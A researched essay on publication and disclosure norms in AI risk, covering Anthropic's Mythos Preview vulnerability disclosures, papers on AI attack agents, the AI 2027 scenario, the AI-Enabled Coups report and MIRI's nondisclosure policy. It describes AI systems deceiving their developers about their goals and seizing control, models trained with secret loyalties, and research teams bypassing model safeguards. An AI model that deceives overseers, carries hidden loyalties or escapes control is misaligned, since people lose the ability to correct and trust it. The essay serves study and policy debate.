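Security researchers tend to keep a software flaw secret only until a fix is out or a deadline passes, because software makers can usually fix a flaw once they know about it. In April 2026 Anthropic had to apply this practice to thousands of flaws at once. Its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found them in widely used software, and its maintainers had fixed almost none of them.

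### Report, repair, publish

In coordinated disclosure, the researcher first tells the software's maintainers privately what is wrong, in enough detail for them to reproduce the problem. The maintainers write a corrected version, called a patch, and send it to users. Later, the researcher publishes the details so users understand why they must update and other programmers can avoid the same mistake.

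The deadline exists because a company has little reason to hurry to fix a flaw that its customers don't know about. The best-known version comes from Google Project Zero (2019), a team that looks for flaws in software from Google and other companies. Under the rules it used until November 2026, a vendor had 90 days to issue a patch. If the vendor issued one on day 40, the team published the flaw on day 70, which gave users 30 days to install the patch. If the vendor issued nothing, the team published on day 90 anyway. Publishing an unpatched flaw exposes users to attack, but the team accepted that risk so that future vendors would take the deadline seriously.

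Willis (2025) announced that Project Zero would also name the vendor, the product and the date the deadline expired about a week after each report, without describing the flaw. Outsiders could then see whether everyone kept to the timetable. OpenAI, by contrast, leaves its disclosure timelines open-ended by default, a policy it calls developer-friendly.

### What Anthropic released in April 2026

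*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 7 April 2026) reported that the model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. This ability came with general improvements in programming and reasoning, without special training by Anthropic. Engineers with no security training could use the model to produce a working attack overnight.

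Anthropic gave selected companies and open-source developers access to the model under a programme called Project Glasswing, but decided not to offer it to the public. ITPro's *Anthropic lets Glasswing partners publicly share Mythos flaws* names Apple, Amazon Web Services, CrowdStrike, Google and Microsoft among the partners. The programme had about 50 partners by late May.

At the time of the announcement, maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential flaws that Anthropic had found. Carlini and colleagues therefore described only a few repaired flaws at length, including a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. They also reported that the search that found it cost under $20,000 for a thousand runs. For the rest, they published totals and general descriptions, and promised to release the details within 135 days of each report (90 days for the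 repair and 45 more for users to install it).

Carlini and colleagues also explained in detail how the model had attacked some older flaws that already had patches. This was the riskier part of the release, because many users are slow to update. They warned that models can now turn a published patch into an attack much faster than a skilled person could.

The claim to have found thousands of serious flaws rested partly on extrapolation. Contractors had checked 198 reports and agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of them. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from 22 May, reviewers had by then completed a larger check of 1,752 open-source flaws that the model rated high or critical. They found that 90.6% were real but only 62.4% deserved such a rating. If that share held for all 6,202 serious flaws that the model had reported in open-source software,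 about 3,900 would deserve the rating.

### How a hash proves possession

Anthropic asked readers to believe in software flaws it would not show them. To make itself accountable, it published 15 cryptographic hashes of reports and attack programs it was withholding.

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length. In April, Anthropic used a version of the public standard SHA-3 that produces 56 characters. Changing a single comma in the file produces a completely different string. Nobody knows a practical way to recover the file from the string, or to make a second file with the same string.

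These properties let a developer commit to a document without showing it. The developer writes the report, computes its hash and publishes only the hash. Months later, when users have had time to install the patch, it publishes the report. Anyone can then run the same function on the report and compare the result with the published hash. If the two match, the developer must have had that exact report when the hash was published.

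Until the developer publishes the report, however, the hash proves almost nothing. Carlini and colleagues concede that the files behind their hashes could be empty. A hash also hides a document's contents only if they are hard to guess. If the document contained only the name of one of a thousand programs, an attacker could hash all thousand names and see which one matched. A long technical report doesn't have this weakness, because nobody could guess its exact wording.

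Anthropic later extended the idea to its whole open-source effort. Its public ledger held 7,349 hashes on 2 November 2026. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), an entry shows only a hash and a date until Anthropic has told the maintainer about the flaw. The entry then shows how serious the flaw is, and it names the project once the disclosure period ends. Anthropic never removes a hash, and it marks the findings it withdraws. Without this rule, a developer could commit to a hundred claims, reveal the thirty that held up and quietly delete the others.

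The dates are less trustworthy than the hashes because they come from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day Anthropic computed or listed the hash. Anyone who wants proof of when Anthropic knew something needs a copy of the ledger that someone else saved at the time.

### Repairs fell behind discoveries

In Project Glasswing's first month, the partners found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, mostly in their own software, and Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser. Companies that own their code can repair it as soon as they find a problem. The work went much more slowly for open-source software, which often depends on volunteers.

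The figures that Anthropic (2026) published for open-source software on 2 November cover all its Claude models, not only Mythos Preview:

| Stage | Number of findings |
|---|---|
| Claude models produced as candidates | 37,966 |
| Outside security firms reviewed | 6,376 |
| Outside firms confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Anthropic reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Maintainers acknowledged | 3,635 |
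| Maintainers patched | 629 |

Maintainers had patched about 12% of the flaws Anthropic reported to them. Some reports were only days old, and Anthropic may have missed unannounced repairs. Still, the 629 patches amount to only 1.7% of the candidates. Nearly seven months earlier, Anthropic had said that under 1% of the potential flaws it had found by April were patched. The two figures don't cover exactly the same software, but they suggest that discovery has grown about as fast as repair.

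Much of the delay comes from checking. In April, Anthropic said that contractors validated every report before it went out. By November, 3,225 of the 5,087 reports had gone to maintainers without that independent check, some because the maintainers had asked for unfiltered findings. Skipping the check gets warnings out sooner but leaves more of the sorting to the maintainers, who have the least time for it.

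Maintainers were already struggling with reports from other people's AI-assisted searches. *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (Walton, 2026) quotes a message from April in which Jeremy Stanley, who works on several open-source projects, complained of a "seemingly unending deluge" of such reports. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down, and its policy is now to agree on a pace with a project before sending it large numbers of findings. Money has helped a little. The Atlantic Council notes that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and others gave $12.5 million in March 2026 to help maintainers deal with the influx, but that is a small sum to spread across the world's open-source software.

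The backlog also made the deadlines harder to meet. In June, the security company VulnCheck noted that ten findings had passed Anthropic's 90-day limit without appearing on the dashboard, and that 168 more would reach it within a month. In November, Anthropic gave maintainers 30 extra days on serious flaws that were already overdue. According to *AI 找漏洞太快*, a report by the Chinese technology site IT之家, Anthropic will start publishing the unrepaired ones on 1 January 2027.

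The extra time may well have protected users, since publishing hundreds of unrepaired flaws at once would have helped criminals. But vendors have less reason to hurry if the researcher extends the deadline whenever many of them miss it. The ledger at least let an outside company see the delay, which would have been impossible if Anthropic had kept the findings entirely private.

### Who was allowed to use the model

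At first, Glasswing partners had to keep their findings inside the programme. The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme* reports that financial regulators objected in private because the programme excluded most of them. A bank outside the programme might be running the same vulnerable software as a partner bank, and its supervisor would not know. In May, Anthropic allowed partners to share findings with regulators, open-source maintainers and the public, provided they followed responsible-disclosure standards (Quartz, 2026). An Anthropic spokeswoman, quoted by Tech Brew, said the partners had originally asked for confidentiality.

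That change shared the findings more widely, but not access to the model. Restricted access favours large firms almost by design, because Anthropic chose partners whose software matters most to everyone else. It argued that repairing such software protects the billions of people who depend on it. This is a good argument for starting with Microsoft or Apple, but the approach does less for a hospital with its own old software, which no partner has a reason to examine. Anthropic advised everyone else to use the models already on sale, since its earlier Claude Opus 4.6 had found serious flaws almost everywhere the company looked.

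In October, Anthropic merged Glasswing into a programme with three levels of access. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports that smaller security firms, open-source maintainers and individual researchers with a record of finding flaws may qualify for the lowest level, which covers defensive work. Only organisations can apply for the middle level, which lets them simulate attacks on systems they are authorised to test. The highest level is for a small group that tests systems such as power grids, and Anthropic and the US government jointly vet its members.

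Anthropic ran 50 trials of multi-stage attack exercises with a later model, Claude Opus 5.5. The model completed 34 with the middle access level's permissions and four with the lowest level's, because safeguards blocked the others. Much defensive work doesn't need that kind of exercise, so the gap overstates what an individual researcher loses. But a professional tester of defences who works alone still can't get the tool that larger competitors use.

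Critics also suspected that withholding the model was marketing. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, said the caution might be justified but had "elements of a publicity stunt". It argued that a company whose model is ahead of its rivals' loses little by holding it back, and gains attention while it prepares a commercial release. People had said much the same about GPT-2.

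This time outsiders had more ways to test the developer's claims. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found one of the largest jumps in cyber capability it had seen. Mozilla could count its own fixes, and by November the dashboard linked about 95 entries in the main public catalogue of software flaws to Anthropic's work. The model was clearly powerful, but Anthropic could still have had a commercial motive.

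Some of the larger claims remain hard to check. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that, by Anthropic's count, partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July. The count comes from a survey of some of the partners, and Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher. The hashes cover only the open-source findings, so nobody outside the partnership can verify the total.

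### How long the secrecy can last

Keeping a flaw secret protects users only while attackers can't find it themselves. Withholding Claude Mythos Preview delays attackers, but other developers are building similar models. The most worrying of these are *open-weight* models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. People who download one can remove its safeguards, and the developer can't monitor how they use it or take it back.

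In July 2026 AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that leading open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by four to seven months on cyber tasks. The gap had been six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. AISI gave the models five attempts at each of 70 short tasks and also had them attack simulated computer networks. The Chinese model GLM-5.2, released in June, matched Claude Opus 4.6 from February on the short tasks. On the simulated networks it matched only Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025. AISI trusts the network result less because it used few networks and none had active defenders.

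If the same gap applied to Mythos Preview, an open-weight equivalent would have arrived between early August and early November 2026. Anthropic's longest disclosure period, 135 days, would just about fit within that time, but the repairs would not be finished, since maintainers had patched only about one in eight of the reported open-source flaws by 2 November.

But the gap may be wider for Mythos Preview. AISI warned that it could not predict from its estimate whether open-weight developers would reproduce the jump that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had made in April. The Decoder reported that in a later joint test by AISI and its American counterpart, Kimi K3 had overtaken GLM-5.2 but still trailed the leading US models by a wide margin at offensive tasks.

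Defenders may have had less time than the headline estimate implies, because finding a flaw is easier than exploiting it. Opus 4.6 was poor at exploiting flaws but very good at finding them. If GLM-5.2 really is its equal, then by June, two months after the Mythos announcement, anyone could download a model that was good at finding flaws. This suggests that outsiders could have found some of the withheld flaws quite early, though it is only an inference because AISI's tasks tested a mixture of skills.

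Anthropic and Google have both concluded that 90 days is now too long to keep a flaw secret. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets a limit of 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for others, starting with flaws it reports from 1 January 2027. A maintainer who is making progress can ask for 14 more days, but the limit is seven days if attackers are already using the flaw. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs* reports that Google's Project Zero will cut its limit to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 in January 2028. Both organisations argue that if one model can find a flaw, someone else is increasingly likely to find it too.

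To illustrate with invented numbers, if attackers have a 2% chance each month of finding a given flaw, it has a 94% chance (0.98³) of staying secret for three months. If the monthly chance rises to 20%, the flaw has only a 51% chance of staying secret for three months, but an 80% chance of staying secret for one. AI has raised q, the chance in the earlier worked example that attackers learn the finding anyway, and so has weakened the case for silence.

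But a shorter deadline only helps if it leads to faster repairs. If a maintainer needs 60 days regardless of the deadline, publishing on day 30 reveals the flaw to every attacker when perhaps only one had found it. ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines* reports that the security researcher Marcus Hutchins expects maintainers to "burn out and give up". Natalie Silvanovich of Project Zero replied that volunteers had fixed every flaw her team reported to them in 2026 within 30 days, except one that took 31. That record is encouraging, but it covers only one team's reports. The much lower repair rate for flaws Anthropic reported suggests that volunteers who can fix one flaw in a month may not be able to fix fifty.

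Some projects have gone further than either company in limiting secrecy. According to CPANSec, the security group for the Perl programming language's software library, the Linux kernel project no longer keeps flaw reports secret if language models generated them, because it believes attackers can generate them too. CPANSec considers immediate publication unfair to volunteers and favours about 14 days of secrecy.

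### Research on AI agents that attack

Coordinated disclosure works for a flaw in one program because the program's owner can fix it. Researchers who build AI agents to carry out cyberattacks mostly use known weaknesses, so they have no single vendor to warn, and their disclosure practices are much less established. *Recognition Without Mitigation*, the review of 54 papers on such agents cited earlier, is based on literature searches from June 2026.

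In 31 of the papers (57%), the researchers acknowledged dual use, meaning that criminals could use the same tool as legitimate testers. Only four papers (7%) stated that the team was withholding or restricting access to its code for security reasons. Another 23 did not mention whether the code was available. So most of the teams that withheld both code and prompts gave no sign that they did so for safety.

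Only 17 papers (31%) offered defenders any advice. Most of it was standard guidance on securing a network, and four papers gave advice specific to attacks by language models. Even among the 31 papers that acknowledged dual use, nearly half contained no countermeasures. Teams that released their code or prompts offered at least general help more often than teams that withheld them (41% against 26%), but with 27 papers in each group, the difference could easily be chance. The review could count only published advice, and some researchers may have warned people privately.

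Nine of the teams deliberately bypassed a language model's safeguards to make their agent work, and none reported telling the model's developer. This omission is harder to excuse because the developer may be able to fix the weakness, so the ordinary procedure of a private report and a deadline would have suited it well. The one team that found a conventional software flaw did report it to the vendor.

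## AI 2027 and AI-enabled coups: publishing scenarios of catastrophe and seizure of power

A software maintainer can fix a flaw before anyone publishes it, but defending against an arms race or a coup requires many people to know about the danger. In April 2025, two small groups published long accounts of such dangers. *AI 2027* describes how a race between the United States and China could end with AI systems beyond human control. *AI-Enabled Coups*, from the Oxford research organisation Forethought, explains how a few people could use AI to take over a country. Neither contains the structure of a toxic molecule or the code for an attack that could have been cut, so any harm from publishing them would come from the ideas themselves.

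### The story in AI 2027

Daniel Kokotajlo worked on governance at OpenAI. According to The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025), he wrote detailed internal reports there on how the race for human-level AI might unfold, and left in 2024 because he thought the company was acting recklessly. So at least one leading laboratory had such analyses when the public did not. Scott Alexander, a well-known blogger and co-author of the AI 2027 scenario, recounts in *Introducing AI 2027* that Kokotajlo then founded the AI Futures Project to write a scenario anyone could read. Alexander rewrote the team's material to make it engaging.

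*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain. It builds AI agents that are good at programming and uses them to speed up its own research, so each generation helps build the next. China, which is short of chips, steals one of the models, and both governments come to see the race as a matter of national security. By autumn 2027, OpenBrain's systems do research better than its staff, who can no longer follow the work. The staff then find signs that the newest system is deceiving them about its goals.

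A small committee of executives and officials has to decide whether to slow down and risk losing the lead. In one ending, the committee carries on, and the AI systems eventually gain control of both countries and wipe out humanity. In the other, the committee slows down, rebuilds the system so that people can monitor its reasoning, and keeps control.

The plot of AI 2027 rests on four claims: that AI systems can take over most AI research, that this speeds the research up enormously, that training does not reliably give a system the goals its developers intended, and that competition stops people from slowing down when they see warning signs. A reader can reject one and keep the others. For example, someone who trusts the training methods could accept the dates and still expect a good outcome.

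A detailed story is also less likely to come true than a vague one. If a scenario has ten steps and each has an 80% chance of following from the last, the whole sequence has about an 11% chance of happening. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, co-author Eli Lifland accepted this trade-off. The team wanted the story to be as plausible as possible at that level of detail, and he thought it was worth working through specific hypotheses even when any particular one is unlikely.

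### What outsiders could check

Kokotajlo and colleagues published their forecasts of computing power, timelines and the pace of automated research alongside the AI 2027 scenario. They say they drew on trend extrapolation, wargames, expert feedback, experience at OpenAI and earlier forecasting successes. Anyone can redo the extrapolation, but outsiders can't check what Kokotajlo learned at OpenAI or how much the wargames' results depended on who played.

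The best known earlier success is a scenario that Kokotajlo wrote more than a year before ChatGPT appeared. Kokotajlo and colleagues acknowledge that it got many things wrong, but it predicted sweeping controls on chip exports and training runs costing $100 million. This is decent evidence of skill, though it would be stronger if someone else had assessed the scenario's accuracy.

The most useful criticism concerned the timelines model, which extrapolated the length of the programming tasks that AI systems can complete. In one version, each doubling of that length took 10% less time than the one before. Suppose the first doubling takes five months. The time needed for n doublings is then

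5 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 0.1 months

Fifteen doublings take about 40 months, thirty take about 48, and any number takes less than 50. Requiring a system to handle tasks about 33,000 times longer would therefore delay its arrival by only eight months. In June 2025 a pseudonymous critic with a background in physics pointed out that this made the forecast barely depend on how capable present systems are, a serious fault in a model meant to start from them. He also found places where the code didn't match the written description.

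The team accepted several of these criticisms and corrected the model, but defended its general approach. In December 2025 it published a replacement that predicted the full automation of programming about three years later than the original had, mainly because the team now expected partly automated research to speed up progress less. An internal report at OpenAI would probably not have received such close scrutiny. The exact dates also gave sceptics specific predictions to bet against. Under a copy of *AI 2027* on the Effective Altruism Forum, one reader offered to bet up to $10,000 against short timelines.

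The title was harder to correct. Lifland told AXRP that 2027 was close to Kokotajlo's median estimate when the team began writing, but that estimate had moved later by the time the scenario appeared. Many more people will have seen the title than will have read the forecasts, let alone the corrections.

### Whether a race scenario encourages racing

AI 2027 may intensify the race it describes. An official who reads that China steals OpenBrain's model and that the future depends on a lead of a few months could easily conclude that America needs a longer lead. Kokotajlo and colleagues write that they have no desire to hype AI, and in their ending without a slowdown both countries lose everything. But the happier ending partly supports the official's conclusion. In it, the American government pools the computing power of OpenBrain's rivals, and the company has time to be cautious because it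 is ahead. The team has said that it doesn't recommend this ending as a plan.

The scenario reached people in power, including JD Vance, the US vice-president, who said in a May 2025 interview that he had read it. In the same interview he wondered whether an American pause would leave the country at the mercy of Chinese AI. Critics had feared this reaction, though he may already have thought so. A congressional commission had called for a "Manhattan Project" for AI in November 2024, months before the scenario appeared. The effects of publication are hard to measure, but it probably added little support for racing China, an idea already popular in Washington, and some supporters of a race may have learned from the scenario for the first time why winning might not save them.

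### How a few people could take over a country

Even a dictator needs soldiers, officials and tax collectors, and they can refuse to obey. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that advanced AI could remove this check by doing those people's work. The suspects they have in mind are mostly heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI companies. They identify three conditions that would make a coup easier:

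- AI systems in the army or government are openly loyal to one leader rather than to the law.
- AI systems have secret loyalties, so they appear to serve an institution but work for someone else.
- A few people have exclusive access to the most capable systems, including ones that are expert in strategy, persuasion or hacking.

These conditions lead to two broad kinds of coup. In one, someone takes power with automated military forces that were built to obey that person, hacked, or built in secret. In the other, AI helps with older methods, such as an elected leader gradually removing checks on his power. There were more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010. Tom Davidson told the podcast 80,000 Hours that few of the military coups took place in mature democracies, but he fears that automated armies could end that pattern.

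All of this depends on AI far more capable than what existed in April 2025. Davidson and colleagues thought that any secret loyalties developers could train into a model at that time would be basic and easy to discover.

"AI-Enabled Coups" proposes safeguards meant to remove the conditions that make a coup possible. Developers would train AI systems to follow the law and to refuse to help anyone insert secret loyalties. Independent auditors would search models for such loyalties, and security measures would apply to even the most senior executives. Armies would buy AI systems from several suppliers, and no single person would command enough of these systems to stage a coup. Governments would avoid merging AI development into one national project unless they needed one to reduce other risks.

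That last proposal conflicts with the happier ending of *AI 2027*, in which concentrating computing power in one company helps prevent catastrophe. That ending also leaves a small committee in charge of the most powerful technology ever built, which is close to what Davidson and colleagues fear. Kokotajlo and Lifland were among the 38 people they thanked by name for comments, so the two groups presumably knew they disagreed. Because both documents are public, legislators can see the disagreement too.

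### Why secrecy looks different when insiders are the threat

Davidson and colleagues want AI developers to publish what their systems can do, who is using them, what rules the systems follow and how large the developer thinks the risk of a coup is. They accept that some of this information could threaten national security, enable misuse or give away trade secrets. In those cases, the developer would publish a redacted version and give the full one to a significant number of its employees, government officials, members of the legislature from all major parties, and expert bodies. Independent auditors would check that the redactions were justified.

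The rule addresses a weakness in the schemes described earlier. The managed access that IBBIS provides for rewritten toxins keeps dangerous files away from strangers, but it relies on the people with access being safe, and a coup would likely come from people with access. Davidson and colleagues therefore consider it most dangerous for a single actor to hold a powerful capability. They would share it with several parties who can watch one another, but not with the public when terrorists might use it.

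The main text of "AI-Enabled Coups" doesn't discuss whether publishing it might give ideas to someone who wants to seize power, and it doesn't mention leaving anything out. The report stays fairly general. Its illustrative stories are a few paragraphs long at most. One involves drones and another a hacked army, but none explains how to do the hacking. This may have been a deliberate choice or just the usual level of detail for a policy report. A sentence on the subject would have done no harm and would have let readers judge the decision.

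### Three layers of a scenario

A scenario can disclose that a danger exists, what conditions make it possible, and how someone would bring it about. Writers can decide separately whether to publish each of these.

| Layer | AI 2027 | AI-enabled coups |
|---|---|---|
| The danger exists | AI systems could escape human control during a race | A small group could seize a state with few or no human supporters |
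| Conditions that enable it | Automated research, unreliable training, fierce competition | Open or secret loyalty to one person, exclusive access to the best systems |
| How to carry it out | Fictional actions by AI systems far beyond today's | Short stories without instructions |

Defenders most need to know the conditions that would make a coup possible. If a parliament knows that the problem is one person's control of the army's machines, it can write a law that requires several people to approve an order, even if it doesn't know how a usurper would disguise that order. It can't do much if it knows only that AI might help someone stage a coup.

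The conditions are also the most awkward layer to publish, because an ambitious leader could use a list of what makes a coup possible to decide what to ask for. But he would need other people to provide most of it, such as a procurement office to buy systems that obey him or a board to grant him unmonitored access, and those people can read the same list. A condition is safer to publish when the attacker needs someone else's cooperation to bring it about. In biology, by contrast, a description of the obstacle that stops most attackers might help one person working alone.

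### Whether dangerous ideas are already everywhere

Some people who study catastrophic risks would make general strategy public and keep technical detail private. One essayist defended this approach because planners need to know about every danger, while an attacker needs to know about only one. The essayist also suggested that the world may already be full of dangerous information. The genomes of pandemic influenza viruses are online, so publishing a similar one makes little difference. An idea that an amateur has after a day's thought is also presumably obvious to specialists, including hostile ones.

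One commenter identified a gap in this argument, pointing out that past weapons programmes struggled to make usable weapons even when they had a suitable pathogen. A genome on the internet is only one of the things needed to make a weapon, and if the others are still scarce, publishing more can increase the risk. The commenter also asked how confident anyone could be that saturation had been reached, given the harm a mistake could cause.

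A second commenter, who works on biosecurity, disputed the assumption about attackers. He argued that a typical criminal or terrorist is not a mastermind and may never think of something that every specialist finds obvious, but can still pick it up from a public discussion. He also doubted that general ideas are safe to publish, because sometimes the idea is the hard part and the technical steps are routine. He recommended telling the relevant scientists and officials first, since in biology they are few and easy to identify, and withheld information can still be published later.

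The replies are convincing about biology. The essayist understated the large differences between a published genome, a hostile intention and a working weapon.

The advice about whom to tell is much harder to apply to coups. A private briefing on AI-enabled coups would go to heads of government, generals and the chief executives of AI companies, the same people Davidson and colleagues worry about. The people who could stop a coup include junior officers, engineers, judges, journalists and opposition politicians, and nobody could brief them all in secret. The public also knows far more about coups than about weaponised pathogens, and books on how past coups succeeded are widely available.

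### What a usurper would learn

Few people could attempt an AI-enabled coup, and those few have clever advisers, so publication might tell them very little. By the time such a coup is possible, they would also have AI to help plan it, which would be more useful than a report. Davidson told 80,000 Hours that a leader who secretly diverted 1% of a future developer's computing power could have the equivalent of a million capable people working on the plot. In the earlier worked example, this corresponds to a q close to 1.

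But that describes the end of the process, and a usurper would have to start earlier. A leader who wants exclusive access in 2030 might have to arrange it in 2027, before any AI system could advise him well, and a report written by humans might help him then. Davidson and colleagues also expect many usurpers to be opportunists who act only if they happen to be in a position to succeed, which they give as a reason to remove the opportunities. This is also the best argument for restraint in publishing, because an opportunist might not notice his opportunity until someone describes it.

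Publication also has to alert enough defenders to outweigh this. Suppose that each informed person in a position to object has a 10% chance of noticing a plot and stopping it. With two such people, the chance that at least one succeeds is 19%. With twenty, it is 88%. The same arithmetic underlies the unilateralist's curse, but here it helps, because a single objector can be enough to stop the plot. The benefit shrinks if the twenty all rely on the same source of information or fear the same boss.

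Fear of a coup could make one more likely. In a comment on the LessWrong announcement of *AI-enabled coups*, a reader described a "cynical world" in which leaders respond by putting their own allies in charge of AI laboratories, or by racing China harder. The reader didn't endorse this view, and others replied that such alliances break easily and that cooperation to prevent any coup is safer. A reader of the Center for AI Safety's newsletter doubted that people would stage a coup to forestall a worse one, because rivals could still run their own AI systems afterwards and the coup wouldn't bring lasting power. Neither argument is likely to deter a leader who hasn't considered it.

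In the same LessWrong discussion, one reader came close to justifying a coup. The reader supposed that a human takeover would destroy a tenth of the future's value and an AI takeover nearly all of it. On that assumption, a human coup that prevented an AI takeover would be worthwhile whenever the chance of an AI takeover was above 10%. Another participant answered that a usurper would have to rely on AI systems with hardly any people to check them, which would be an ideal opportunity for a system with goals of its own. If the systems did hand power to the usurper, they were probably trustworthy already, and the coup had prevented very little. An ambitious executive who had worked out the case for a coup in private might never have heard this objection.

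### What silence costs

Before 2025, few people had written down in detail how AI might lead to catastrophe. In an online Q&A, a researcher asked a prominent AI alignment specialist why. He guessed that people avoid concrete stories because they are almost certainly wrong, and it is demoralising to publish something that a better-informed reader will find incoherent. Writing one is also slow and hard, and it isn't clear what anyone should do with the result. Many of the people most interested in the future expected AI to improve so suddenly that there wasn't much of a story to tell.

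These reasons were embarrassment and effort, not fear of helping an attacker, so the silence had no security benefit to offset its harm. The researcher who asked the question described that harm. Someone who worries that AI systems will run the world in ways people can't understand should study different problems from someone who worries about a single system with a subtly wrong objective. If neither writes the worry down, they may disagree for years about research priorities without finding out why.

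(The opposite concern, that published scenarios might teach AI systems to misbehave, has a section of its own below.)

Other researchers have already built on the coup report. Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* summarises a paper by Kwon and colleagues that sets out a technical programme on secret loyalties, one of the report's three conditions. They classify secret loyalties by how narrow the trigger is and how freely the model chooses its actions, and they want researchers to test whether existing defences work. *Mythos and AI-enabled coups* applies the report's ideas to Anthropic's model and argues that, as hacking ability like Mythos's spreads to other developers and eventually to open models, fewer people would be needed to cause political disruption at an opportune moment.

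Kwon and colleagues also propose building models with secret loyalties so that others can reproduce and study them. Auditors need such models to practice on, just as the makers of DNA-screening software needed rewritten toxins. But the training recipe is the kind of detail that the coup report almost entirely left out, and whoever builds the first convincing example will have to decide who gets to see it.

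## MIRI and Conjecture: keeping alignment research private by default

Alignment researchers try to make AI systems reliably do what people intend. When they hesitate to publish, they are usually worried about other AI developers, because a safety discovery may also show them how to build more powerful systems before anyone knows how to control them. In response, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, and Conjecture, a London start-up, reversed the usual practice by keeping their research private unless they had a reason to publish it.

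### How safety research can make AI more capable

Safety and capability overlap partly because an unreliable system isn't much use. Connor Leahy, who runs Conjecture and had earlier decided against publishing his copy of GPT-2, suggested that poor alignment is one of the main limits on how useful current models are, so removing that limit also makes them more powerful. He thought people doing practical alignment work were almost certain to come across ideas for improving capabilities.

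The best-documented example comes from interpretability, the study of how AI models work internally. In 2022, researchers described *induction heads*, parts of a language model that detect a repeated pattern and continue it. If "Mrs Dalloway" appears earlier in a text and "Mrs" comes up again, an induction head helps the model predict "Dalloway". An engineer who knows that good language models have this ability can check whether a new design has it too.

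*Interpretability Externalities Case Study* traces the influence of this work on H3 and Hyena, two alternatives to the transformer design behind most language models, and treats that influence as a worrying side effect. The Hyena team wrote that its work would not have been possible without earlier research that included the induction heads paper. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, a Stanford University page, also credits induction heads with leading to better models of this type, but counts this in interpretability's favour.

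The case study's author doubted that H3 and Hyena would bring powerful AI much closer, because such designs seemed unlikely to overtake the best existing ones. An acknowledgement also can't show how long the same advance would have taken without the earlier paper. Another researcher knew of older papers that credited interpretability for some improvement, but of none that had improved the leading models. These few failures are only mildly reassuring, because most new ideas in machine learning don't last, whatever their origin, and a single lasting one could have a large effect.

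### MIRI's decision in 2018

MIRI had worked for years on the mathematical foundations of AI and published much of what it found. In 2017 it began a new programme to find ways to build AI systems that people could understand from the start, without relying on today's machine learning. In *2018 Update*, Soares (2018) announced that most of MIRI's results would now be "nondisclosed-by-default". MIRI would keep them internal unless it explicitly decided to release them, usually because it expected a specific benefit to safety.

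Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, explained the danger with two analogies. Interval arithmetic calculates with a lower and an upper bound instead of a single number, so the user knows how large the error can be. It doesn't make computers faster, and a safety result like it would be fine to publish widely. Probability theory, by contrast, was central to the discovery of machine learning, even though nobody can sort cat pictures with it alone. MIRI couldn't tell in advance which of the two its own results would resemble, and finding out might take years, so it wanted to be able to wait before publishing.

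Soares also thought researchers work better in private. He and his colleagues had caught themselves flinching from ideas whose consequences they hadn't thought through. MIRI tried closed rooms and retreats, where everyone understood that nothing would be shared outside without a long and irritating approval process, and the researchers reported that they could think more freely there. Under the new policy, they could tell colleagues about an idea first and decide later whether it was safe to share with outsiders. The evidence for this benefit is thin because it comes from MIRI's own staff, who were describing an arrangement they had chosen.

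Finally, Soares argued that outsiders would lose little. He compared MIRI's unfinished ideas to Michael Faraday's laboratory notebooks, which few scientists needed to read once James Clerk Maxwell had reduced their contents to a few equations. Writing for a wide audience takes time, and Soares found that readers of MIRI's papers often misunderstood their purpose.

Much of this argument is about researchers' ability to concentrate and has little to do with danger. A mathematician with a harmless subject might also want to work undisturbed and publish only when the ideas are clear, but a delay would be enough for her. Only the worry about capabilities can justify withholding a finished result, and that was the part of the argument MIRI was least able to assess.

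Soares expected keeping research private to have substantial drawbacks. MIRI would find it harder to recruit people and judge their work, raise money, help researchers elsewhere and get useful criticism from them. He also acknowledged that the longer MIRI waited to publish, the more likely others were to waste time finding the same things.

### What became of the private programme

Two years later, Soares wrote in MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) that the programme had "largely failed". Neither he nor Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. Soares didn't know whether it had failed because MIRI had carried out the research badly, because the subject was too hard, or because the underlying theory was wrong. Some staff left, while others tried to rescue parts of the work.

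Secrecy may have had nothing to do with this failure, since plenty of public research fails too and MIRI's goal was unusually ambitious. But an outside expert might have spotted a flaw in the theory, and Soares had predicted that MIRI would get less help of this kind. The update described the failed work only in general terms, so researchers considering a similar approach could learn little about which mistakes to avoid.

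Outsiders also couldn't judge how MIRI was doing until it told them. Most of its other research was private by default too, and MIRI warned that what it did publish was unrepresentative. Donors still gave about $6.4 million in 2020, against spending of slightly more than $7.4 million, but they had to rely largely on their trust in the people involved.

Nobody outside MIRI can say how dangerous the unpublished results were. Most of the progress in AI since 2018 has come from deep learning, the approach MIRI was trying to avoid, so rivals would probably have gained less from its work than it feared. Soares had written that the risk would be smaller if existing methods were already close to producing human-level AI, but he didn't want a policy that was safe only in that case.

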